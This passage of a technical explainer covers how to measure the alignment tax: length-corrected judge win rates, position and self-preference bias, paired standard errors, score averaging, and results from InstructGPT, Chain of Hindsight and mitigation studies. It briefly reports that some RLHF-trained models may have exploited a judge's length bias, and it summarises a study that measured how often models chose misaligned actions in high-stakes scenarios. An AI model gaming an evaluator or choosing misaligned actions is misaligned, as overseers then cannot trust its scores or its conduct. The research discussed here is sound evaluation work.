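The "model" term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, and the "instruction" term adjusts for the difficulty of each request. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh flattens out, a huge difference has little more effect than a large one. After fitting, the win rate is recomputed with Δ set to zero. If the length term is 0.6 on some instruction and the other terms cancel, the chance of winning is 65% before the correction and 50% after it.

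Each cell of the table gives the win rate before the correction and then after it.

| Answers requested | GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | GPT-4, June 2023 | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 22.9 → 41.9 | 9.4 → 21.6 | 9.2 → 18.2 |
| Ordinary | 50.0 → 50.0 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 |
| Detailed | 64.3 → 51.6 | 23.2 → 33.8 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

The range shrinks from 41 points to 10 for the baseline and from about 14 or 15 to 12 for the two weaker models, although the weaker models' improvement is larger relative to their scores. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise found that a Llama 3 8B model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

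Correcting for length raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. The corrected score is therefore important when comparing models before and after alignment. However, some requests deserve a long answer, and the regression can't distinguish useful detail from padding. An evaluator should publish the raw and corrected win rates, along with the average length of each model's answers.

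#### Position and the judge's own style

Judges may also favour the answer in a particular position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 by showing each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders. They define position bias as the distance between 50% and the first answer's share of wins. It was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. If Qwen3 8B compared two equally good models and one always had the favoured position, that model would appear to win 69% of the time. Running both orders and averaging the results removes this advantage.

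Repeating the test in the same order would not have exposed the problem. Qwen3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, among the highest, because it was consistently biased.

A judge's preference for its own style is harder to cancel. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews evidence that judges recognise and favour their own text, and later work that traced this partly to how familiar the text is to the judge. If GPT-4 wrote the training answers and is also the judge, the aligned model may win partly because its style is now closer to GPT-4's. Using a judge from another developer's model family helps. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that a jury of smaller judges from several developers can reduce bias, but also that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so adding jurors brings less independence than their number suggests.

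### How far judges agree with people

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured agreement on 438 instructions in eleven categories, from brainstorming to reasoning over tables. Each instruction came with an answer written by a person. For each instruction, they paired each of four models' answers with one from Llama 3.1 405B. Four people gave their preference on each of the 1,752 pairs.

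To score a method, the researchers left out each annotator in turn and compared the method's choice with the majority choice of the remaining three. They scored human performance the same way, using the left-out annotator's choice in place of the method's.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.2% |
| Always the longer answer | 43.1% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 59.4% |
| More word overlap with the human-written answer | 60.3% |
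| Llama 3.1 70B as judge | 66.2% |
| The same judge, with the human-written answer in its prompt | 67.9% |
| Best method for each category | 69.4% |
| A single person | 67.0% |

The best combination uses the Llama judge for most categories, with or without the human-written answer, and a measure of text similarity for open questions and fact checking. Its score of 69.4% is probably a little high, because the researchers picked the best method for each category on the same annotations they used to score it. A method can also beat the human score of 67.0% without judging answers better than people do, because one person's choice is an unreliable predictor of what three others will prefer, and the method can score higher by predicting the usual choice.

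Agreement between people ranged from 59.5% on open questions to 74.3% on numerical data. A win rate on brainstorming is therefore a weaker measure of quality than one on extracting figures from a table. Annotators here also tended to prefer the shorter answer, so a judge that favors longer answers doesn't necessarily reflect human preferences.

Newer judges are much better at recognising correct answers, but agreement on preferences has barely moved. Norman and colleagues report Cohen's κ, another measure of agreement beyond chance:

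κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

All 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench preferences, with GPT-5.4 (0.457) barely ahead of GPT-4o (0.451). On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right, GPT-4o scored 0.31, GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, so a model can do well at one kind of judgement and poorly at the other. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, which may have lowered these scores.

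They also stress that raw agreement makes judges look far better on MT-Bench than κ does. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a κ of 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, because 84.9% agreement would give a κ of 0.77 if the three verdicts (first, second or tie) were equally common. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and disagreement over ties probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. Anyone who reports a judge's agreement rate should also say how ties were handled.

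Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is encouraging, but the correlations are oddly small, since 2,391 pairs of unrelated numbers would typically correlate at about 0.02 by chance. They used one set of instructions for the judge and warn against generalising. Dubois and colleagues tested more directly whether padding helps an answer by asking one model for longer and shorter answers, which Norman and colleagues didn't do.

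Model judges do better with narrow questions. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to sort answers into five types and flag stereotypes. The model agreed with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other. When it labeled 200 answers a second time, 96.5% got the same type and 94.0% got the same stereotype label. Evaluators should replace "which answer is better?" with a few specific questions when they can.

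When comparing a base model directly with its aligned version, the judge should come from a different family than the model that wrote the alignment data, and it should see each pair of answers in both orders. People who don't know which model wrote which answer should also judge about a hundred of the pairs. Where human-written answers exist, the HREF results support including them in the judge's prompt if the judge is a capable model, though the smallest Llama judge did worse with them.

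### Classification and generation side by side

The standard errors in the table assume a score of 50% and one verdict per item.

| | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 1/*k* with *k* options, or the share of the most common label if that is higher | Near 0 for exact match and code; above 0 for word overlap, since wrong answers share words with the reference; 50% in a win rate means a draw with the opponent |
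| Range in practice | From chance to 100% | Full range for code and answer matching; narrow for ROUGE-L (0.18 to 0.24 for all the GPT-3 and InstructGPT summaries); dependent on the opponent for win rates |
| Noise | Mainly the choice of items: standard error of 0.4 points on MMLU | Also random sampling of answers and the judge's inconsistency: from the items alone, 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 3.9 on HumanEval |
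| Cost | Low with option scoring, which needs no written reply | A full reply for every item, plus running tests or paying for a second model |
| Bias against aligned models | First-token scoring, when the reply opens with other words | Exact match, token F1 and BLEU with short references; cutting at the first newline; tight length limits |
| Bias towards aligned models | Lettered options, which alignment training practises; leaving refusals out of the total | Judges that favour long answers or a familiar style; token recall, if the aligned model writes more |

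## Averaging the scores and testing whether a difference is real

A benchmark is a sample of questions. If its creators had written different questions of the same kind, the base model and the aligned model would both have scored slightly differently, so a gap of a point or two between them may be luck. The standard error measures how large that luck typically is. For an accuracy *p* on *n* items,

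SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 3.0 points on RTE, which has 277 items, and 6.7 points on CB, a three-way entailment set with 56 items. A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so a score of 50% on CB is compatible with a true accuracy from 37% to 63%. For scores that can be fractions, such as token F1, the evaluator calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by √n.

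### Pairing the items

Someone who has only two published accuracies must treat them as independent, which gives the difference a standard error of √(SE² of one + SE² of the other). This overstates the noise, because both models answered the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the scores item by item and working from those differences:

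SE of the difference = √(Var(d) / n), where dᵢ = aligned score on item *i* − base score on item *i*

With right-or-wrong answers, *d* is +1 on an item that the aligned model gains, −1 on an item it loses and 0 on the rest. If *g* and *l* are the shares of gains and losses, Var(d) = g + l − (g − l)². Here are invented results on 1,000 items:

| | Base right | Base wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned right | 550 | 80 |
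| Aligned wrong | 50 | 320 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 63%. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points and the interval would run from −1.3 to 7.3, which includes zero. Pairing the scores by item reduces the standard error to 1.1 points and narrows the interval to 0.8 to 5.2, because the 870 items with the same outcome for both models no longer add noise.

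Pairing results by item works especially well for comparing a model before and after alignment, because the two versions share their pretraining and should agree on most items. It requires no extra runs, only each version's result on each item.

An evaluator can also calculate in advance the smallest difference a benchmark could detect. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference at the 5% significance level, that difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error. The table uses the validation set sizes in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) for every benchmark except MMLU. Its last column assumes that a fifth of the items change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

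| Set | Items | SE of one score at 50% | Smallest detectable difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| WSC, yes/no version | 104 | 4.9 | 12.3 |
| RTE | 277 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The example uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between two sets of scores, but the correct value is 1/12, because each set has a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5. This correction lowers the number to 727. But right-or-wrong answers are noisier than the continuous scores in that example. If a fifth of the answers change between right and wrong, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,700 questions.

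All these formulas rely on a normal approximation, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, consider inadequate below a few hundred items. McNemar's exact test avoids this approximation. If alignment made no difference, each item whose result changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Suppose the aligned model gains six items on CB and loses two. Its accuracy rises by 7.1 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time.

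### Repeated answers, seeds and related questions

A model that samples its answers gets a different score on each run, even with the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, and more answers can cut it by at most two thirds. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.

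When a model answers each of 198 questions ten times, the standard error has to be computed from the 198 per-question averages, because the 1,980 answers are not independent observations. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Doing so changes the model under test, and in one of his examples it triples the part of the variance that repeated answers can't remove.

Papers often report an average "over five seeds" without explaining whether the seed controlled the sampling of answers, the random choice of the one-shot example or the alignment training itself. Repeating the evaluation with five different examples shows whether a gain depends on the example, but the training must be repeated to show whether the method produces the gain reliably. Neither kind of repetition reduces the noise from having a limited number of test questions, since five runs on 56 questions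 still test the same 56 questions.

Standard errors that account only for variation among the items therefore understate how much another laboratory's result could differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The paper's own method includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. If the pipeline finds a difference there, the differences it finds between two models can't be trusted.

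Related questions cause a similar problem. DROP asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. A clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each passage before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ over passages ( Σ over the passage's questions (dᵢ − mean of d) )² )

Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error of single scores of Anthropic models from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Several wordings of one question also form a cluster.

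### Many tasks at once

Testing many tasks makes a false positive likely. If alignment changed nothing and an evaluator ran independent tests on 22 tasks at the 5% level, at least one would come out significant 68% of the time. Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/22, the next with 0.05/21 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

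*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to several models. It compares six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives 15 pairs, and concludes that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates much of this analysis. Naming one main outcome before running the tests and treating the rest as exploratory also limits false positives.

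### Why raw scores should not be averaged

Accuracy, F1, BLEU and win rate can all be reported on a scale from 0 to 100, but a one-point difference means something different on each. The example scores are invented.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| DROP, token F1 | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| Translation, BLEU | 30 | 26 | −4 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 10 | 40 | +30 |
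| Average | 33.8 | 41.0 | +7.3 |

The average rises by 7.3 points even though the first three scores, taken together, fall slightly. The win rate determines the result because win rates change a lot, and the size of that change would have been different against another opponent.

Averages of similar tasks can also mislead, because chance levels differ between tasks. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) weighted the eight language-understanding tasks in *SuperGLUE* equally because they had no fair way to weight them differently. A baseline that always gave the most common answer averaged 47.1, while a simple model that used word vectors averaged 44.3.

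*Rescaling* each score from chance to the maximum, with the formula given earlier for classification, removes that problem but magnifies noise. On a task with two options, it doubles every gain and every standard error, so small yes/no sets have more influence on the average. Setting the maximum is also partly a matter of judgement. People scored only 80.0% on WiC, SuperGLUE's test of word senses, so 100% may be out of reach. BLEU and win rate have no obvious chance level or attainable maximum. Scores below chance should stay negative after rescaling, because setting them to zero would hide further losses.

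*Average rank* avoids combining scores on different scales by ranking the models on each task and averaging the ranks. But a win by 0.1 points then counts as much as a win by 30, and adding a third model can change the gap in average rank between the other two. With only a base model and its aligned version, the method amounts to counting the tasks each model wins.

The best default for comparing a model before and after alignment is to average scores separately for each task type. One average can cover rescaled classification scores and another pass rates on code, with win rates reported on their own. This gives no single overall score, but it prevents a gain in multiple choice from masking a loss in translation.

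An average still needs an error bar. For *m* independent tasks with equal weights,

SE of the average = (1/m) · √(SE₁² + … + SEₘ²)

so the smallest sets contribute most of the noise. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, measure the tax as the fall in an equal-weight average of MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a full set of harmlessness preferences cost 5.42 points. A random 5% of the data cost 1.08, and the 5% chosen by their method cost 0.93. The full set clearly did more damage, but the gap of 0.15 between the two small samples is hardly more than one HumanEval problem, which by itself moves the average by at least 0.12.

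Weighting also matters within a benchmark. Biderman and colleagues note that averaging MMLU over its 57 subjects instead of over all its questions shifts the result by several points.

### The 22 tasks of Chain of Hindsight

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) is a good case for these checks because it reports the score for every task. The method fine-tunes a model on sequences in which a worse answer follows a label such as "Bad" and a better one follows "Good". At test time, the prompt includes the "Good" label. Liu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, and compared it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. To look for an alignment tax, they ran 22 tasks with the LM Evaluation Harness.

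The last three columns are calculations from their task scores, before rounding. The standard error treats the 22 differences as a sample of tasks.

| Setting | GPT-J | Supervised | Chain of Hindsight | Gain over GPT-J | SE of the gain | Gain without WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.60 | 40.54 | 40.95 | +0.35 | 0.37 | +0.07 |
| One-shot | 42.53 | 42.53 | 43.14 | +0.60 | 0.33 | +0.34 |
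| Few-shot | 39.38 | 39.59 | 39.98 | +0.60 | 0.28 | +0.36 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning lowered average performance, possibly through an alignment tax, and that their own method is less susceptible to it. But the supervised model's average score fell only in the zero-shot setting, by 0.06 points. It did not change in the one-shot setting and rose by 0.21 points in the few-shot setting.

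Most of the new method's 0.35-point zero-shot gain over GPT-J comes from one small task, WSC, where it scored 42.8% against GPT-J's 36.5%. Averaged over 22 tasks, that 6.3-point difference adds 0.29 points. Although its average was higher, the new method beat GPT-J on 10 tasks, lost on 11 and tied on one. Its few-shot gain is about two standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence of a real improvement.

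#### Scores that a constant answer would get

The WSC in this table is SuperGLUE's version, in which the model decides whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. Its 104 items are unbalanced by design. Wang and colleagues report that always giving the more common answer, "no", scores 63.5%, so always answering "yes" must score 36.5%, which is exactly GPT-J's result. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which evaluated several open models with the same harness, also lists 36.5% for GPT-J and two unrelated models.

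When different models get identical scores, it is often a sign that they give the same answer to every question. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (2021) found that half the models on that benchmark's leaderboard scored the same on its Winograd task as a baseline that always chooses the majority label.

If GPT-J did answer "yes" every time, a model could reach 42.8% without understanding any of the sentences. Switching 24 of those answers to "no" at random would correct about 15 and make about 9 wrong, a gain of about 6 points. That split would not be significant under McNemar's test (p = 0.31). The new model also still scores lower than a coin toss or always answering "no" would.

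GPT-J's 41.1% on CB, or 23 of 56 items, probably also comes from giving the same answer to every item. The most common label covers 28 items, and the SuperGLUE paper mentions that few items are labelled "neutral". If the other 28 split into 23 and 5, always giving the second most common label would score 41.1%. The paper doesn't give the label counts, so this is an inference, but tallying the model's answers would settle it.

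BoolQ, RTE and WiC have the same problem in a milder form. On these three tasks and on CB and WSC, all three models scored lower zero-shot than they would have by always choosing the most common label. These five tasks account for 0.33 points of the 0.35-point gain. The average gain on the other 17 tasks was 0.03 points.

#### The LAMBADA rows

The table lists scores of 5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-J on two versions of LAMBADA. These are implausible as accuracies, since GPT-J got 68.3% zero-shot in *GPT-NeoX-20B*. The LAMBADA scores can't all be perplexities either, because both fine-tuned models have a score of 0.9, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is never below 1.

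Other rows are also too low. GPT-J has 49.7% on WinoGrande and 54.3% on ARC-Easy, compared with 64.0% and 67.0% in the *GPT-NeoX-20B* paper. Liu and colleagues say they took GPT-J's numbers from its original paper and measured the other models themselves, so the columns may come from different set-ups. However, the fine-tuned models have much the same odd scores, which suggests a fault common to all three columns. Either problem would make a difference of a third of a point impossible to interpret.

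#### What the table leaves out

Every task in the table except LAMBADA is a choice among options, and LAMBADA requires only a one-word answer. None of the tasks involves writing summaries, conversations, translations or worked solutions, although the preference data consisted of summaries, dialogues and answers to questions. People preferred the new method's summaries to GPT-J's by 57.5% to 19.9%, so the training did change how the model writes.

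The table is therefore some evidence against a large alignment tax on multiple-choice tasks. This evidence is limited because GPT-J already scored near or below chance on several of those tasks, and the table wouldn't show damage to free generation.

### What a report should state

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a count of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16% ran any statistical test. It also complains that error bars often have no clear label. Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to release their evaluation code, since written descriptions tend to omit details that change scores. With or without the code, a report on a base model and its aligned version should state at least the following:

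- *Models.* The exact version of each model, the training stages between them, and the origin of any score copied from another paper.
- *Tasks.* The dataset version and split, the number of items and clusters, and the result of the contamination check.
- *Prompts.* The full text with any chat template, the examples and how the evaluator drew them, and how many prompts the evaluator tried on each model.
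- *Answers.* The temperature, length limit and stopping rule, and the number of answers per question.
- *Scoring.* The option-ranking or extraction rule, the treatment of refusals and unreadable replies, the judge and its instructions, and the version of the evaluation library.
- *Results for each task.* Both scores, the chance level, the score of the best constant answer, and the paired difference with a 95% confidence interval. The report should say what varied to produce the interval, such as items, example draws or training runs.
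- *Averages.* The formula and weights, whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results, and the average without its most influential task.
- *Item-level outputs.* Every model's answer to every question, in a file that others can download. Readers can then run paired tests, try another scoring rule, or count how often a model answered "yes" on WSC.

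## What comparisons before and after alignment have found

OpenAI reported in March 2022 that alignment training had lowered GPT-3's scores on several benchmarks, but Anthropic reported in April that similar training had improved its large models on almost every test. Later studies have found both losses and gains, some of them tiny, such as the third of a point in the Chain of Hindsight paper. Much of the disagreement comes from which baselines the studies used and how they scored answers.

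### InstructGPT's scores

Ouyang and colleagues published benchmark scores for GPT-3 and three kinds of model trained from it. The supervised model learned only from human-written demonstrations. The PPO model was trained by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. InstructGPT was also trained with PPO, but with ordinary pretraining text mixed in. The table covers the 175-billion-parameter versions.

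| Benchmark | Examples | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 0 | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| | 15 | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 0 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | 15 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2, token F1 | 0 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | 4 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, token F1 | 0 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
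| | 4 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, BLEU | 0 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | 15 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The columns aren't strictly successive stages, because PPO started from a separate supervised model whose training had included some pretraining text.

The clearest gain was on RTE, where PPO raised zero-shot accuracy by 14.1 points, about three and a half standard errors even without pairing the two models' answers by item. GPT-3 had scored only 6 points above chance, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to answer yes or no when asked. But the PPO model was still 9.7 points ahead when both models were given fifteen examples in the prompt.

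Scores on tasks with written answers fell. With PPO alone, they fell by 20.6 points on SQuADv2, 14.5 on DROP and 14.8 on translation. Scoring could explain part of this, because token F1 penalises full sentences and answers are cut at the first newline. If scoring explained most of it, examples that show the right format should close most of the gap. Examples halved the loss on DROP, but SQuADv2 still fell by 17.8 points and translation by 13.4. Reference translations are full sentences, so replying in sentences is a poor explanation for the translation loss. PPO alone probably made the model somewhat worse at these tasks. The effect on summaries can't be determined from the two summarisation rows because they are identical.

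#### Mixing in pretraining text

To limit the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to what the training maximises:

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(pretraining text)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for reply *y* to prompt *x*, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The β term is the usual KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The γ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. γ was 27.8, and training used eight pretraining examples for every reply in the reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time.

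With examples in the prompt, mixing pretraining updates into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning brought its SQuADv2 score back to GPT-3's level and its DROP score to within 2 points of GPT-3's. In the zero-shot setting, it still scored 12.3 points below GPT-3 on DROP and 4.5 points below on SQuADv2. Its translation scores remained below GPT-3's in both settings. Its HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's, although the extra pretraining may explain this.

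Strengthening the KL penalty, which would have taken less compute than adding pretraining text, did not remove the losses on DROP and SQuADv2. The researchers raised β from 0.02 to as much as 2 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without any pretraining text, and the reward dropped considerably. A likely reason the losses remained is that the penalty compares the two models only on replies to the training prompts, so it does not constrain the model on reading tests, whereas the pretraining text covers a very wide range of inputs.

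Mixing in pretraining text also helped less as training continued. In a training run twice as long, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on both reading tests fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

### Small models lost and large ones gained

The long prompt that Askell and colleagues tested lowered small models' accuracy on Python problems and raised large models' accuracy. The gains appeared in the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, on both HumanEval and QuixBugs, another set of short programming problems. On LAMBADA, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every model size.

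They also trained the prompt into the weights, a method they call context distillation. It minimises

KL( p₀(text | prompt) ‖ p(text) )

so that the new model *p*, without the prompt, predicts text as the original model p₀ does with it. The small loss on LAMBADA appeared here too. The programming losses are instructive because a prompt leaves the weights alone. The small models can't have forgotten how to program, and Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused them. A measured tax therefore needn't mean that any ability has gone.

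Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the same dependence on model size with full RLHF. Small models lost heavily in average accuracy across MMLU, LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, two ARC sets and TriviaQA. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved zero-shot and stayed level few-shot, without any pretraining text mixed into the RLHF training. When RLHF was applied to models already fine-tuned on Python, the small ones also got worse at HumanEval and the large ones got better, although the human feedback contained hardly any code.

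The size effect has two possible confounders. The feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training text resembled what the largest models would write anyway. The multiple-choice prompts also listed the options, which Bai and colleagues say tends to help large models and hurt small ones, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from large models being better at using a list of options.

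The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA. Of the seven tests, only TriviaQA and LAMBADA ask for a free-text answer, and LAMBADA's is a single word. This makes the results less at odds with OpenAI's, since InstructGPT's worst losses were also on written answers.

Bai and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning narrows a model's range of likely outputs, which can disrupt tests that permit only a few fixed answers. They encountered this when measuring gender bias with sentences such as "The CEO was a". Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the plain models to continue with a gendered word, so a comparison of "man" with "woman" would have been mostly noise. They reworded the sentences until gendered words were likely again. Guo and colleagues measured the same problem, low option mass, in 2026. The problem led Bai and colleagues to expect tests that sample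 text or involve people to work better.

### Methods for reducing the tax

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the alignment tax over the course of training. They first instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open base model, and used the result as their baseline. They then ran repeated rounds of preference training. In each round, the model generated several replies to each prompt, a reward model selected the best one, and the model trained on the selected replies.

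As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension declined, while accuracy on commonsense questions rose and then fell. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice tests and stopped early would therefore have reported an improvement.

They then compared several remedies, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. All of these reduced the tax and all gave up some reward. Almost everywhere, the best trade-off came from averaging the weights before and after the preference training:

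θ = (1 − α) · θ(before) + α · θ(after)

An α of 0.5 puts every weight halfway between its two values. The developer can choose α after training. Averaging also beat replaying pretraining data on two of three groups of tests, even when there was four times as much replayed text as preference data. Lin and colleagues point out that the replayed text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

#### Removing the conflicting part of each update

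Sun and colleagues, in February 2026, intervened during training instead. Every few steps, their method computes gradients on small samples of general data. These show which changes to the weights would most affect performance on that data. The method then removes the part of each safety gradient *g* that points in those directions:

g′ = g − Σ ⟨g, uⱼ⟩ uⱼ

The uⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general-data gradients. To a first approximation, a small step along g′ leaves the loss on the general samples unchanged. 100 or 200 examples per direction were enough, though training took about 60% longer than plain supervised fine-tuning.

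The table shows the results of DPO safety training on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A higher StrongREJECT score means safer responses. AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text, and SimpleQA consists of hard factual questions.

| Test (Sun and colleagues) | Before | Plain DPO | Weights averaged | General data mixed in | Gradients projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 56.6 | 97.7 | 73.2 | 57.3 | 85.9 |
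| MMLU | 71.1 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 71.4 | 71.6 |
| IFEval | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.8 |
| AdvGLUE | 46.3 | 33.2 | 45.4 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Plain DPO lowered scores by 4.9 points on MMLU and 26.1 on IFEval, so testing only knowledge would have missed most of the damage. Mixing in general data, averaging, and projection each recovered most of the lost performance. Mixing in general data kept almost none of the safety gain, while averaging kept less than half and projection about 70%.

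The paper's summary figure makes projection look better than this. That figure, the "average gain", is the mean percentage change from the starting score over ten benchmarks, and it rises from 4.5% with plain DPO to 24.9% with projection. SimpleQA accounts for 14.7 of those 20.4 points. Its starting score is only 1.90% correct, so the difference between 0.25% with plain DPO and 3.05% with projection becomes a large percentage change. Sun and colleagues advise against relying on the average.

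The same DPO training lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score by only 1.1 points, but it also raised the model's StrongREJECT score by only 19 points, compared with 41 for Llama. The small IFEval loss therefore doesn't show that Qwen is more robust. When supervised training followed by DPO raised Qwen's StrongREJECT score to 95.5, its IFEval score fell by 12.4 points.

#### Choosing the preference data

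In August 2026, Kim and colleagues filtered the preference data and kept the training algorithm unchanged. They rated a preference pair as risky if the starting model already strongly favoured one of the two answers, if the answers differed greatly in length, or if the wording resembled general data representing the skills they wanted to preserve. They trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk.

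To test the first criterion, they sorted the pairs by it and trained separate models on each fifth. Training on the safest fifth lowered the average score on five ability benchmarks by 0.08 points, while training on the riskiest fifth lowered it by 3.48. Models trained on the riskiest fifth also learned less about human preferences.

Much of the reduction in performance loss in the main experiment came from using less data. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the full set of harmlessness preferences lowered its score by 1.49 points, while a random 5% lowered it by 0.70 and the selected 5% by 0.13. Selecting the data made more of a difference to alignment itself, at least on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the selected 5% raised preference accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 7.0 for a random 5% and 8.7 for the full set.

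Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model assigns the preferred reply a higher total log-probability. Longer replies have lower totals, so a model's accuracy can change with its length bias. Preference accuracy also doesn't measure what the model would write.

### Adding alignment data to ordinary training

The methods above are meant to protect abilities during a separate alignment stage. Two other 2026 projects included alignment data in training that also builds abilities, and compared the resulting model with a parallel one trained without that data.

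Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. They then tested whether the models chose an aligned or a misaligned action. The base model trained without the added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. On questions from sources that had no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%, which is good evidence that the effect extended beyond the scenarios in the training text.

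The researchers then put all the models through the same instruction tuning and DPO before testing their ability. "Throughout" means the documents were present from the start of pretraining, while "midtraining" and "final 1%" mean they came only near the end.

| Benchmark and examples (Tice and colleagues) | No added documents | Throughout | Midtraining | Final 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 0 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
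| ARC-Easy, 25 | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K, 10 | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense), 10 | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval, 0 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (factual questions), 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
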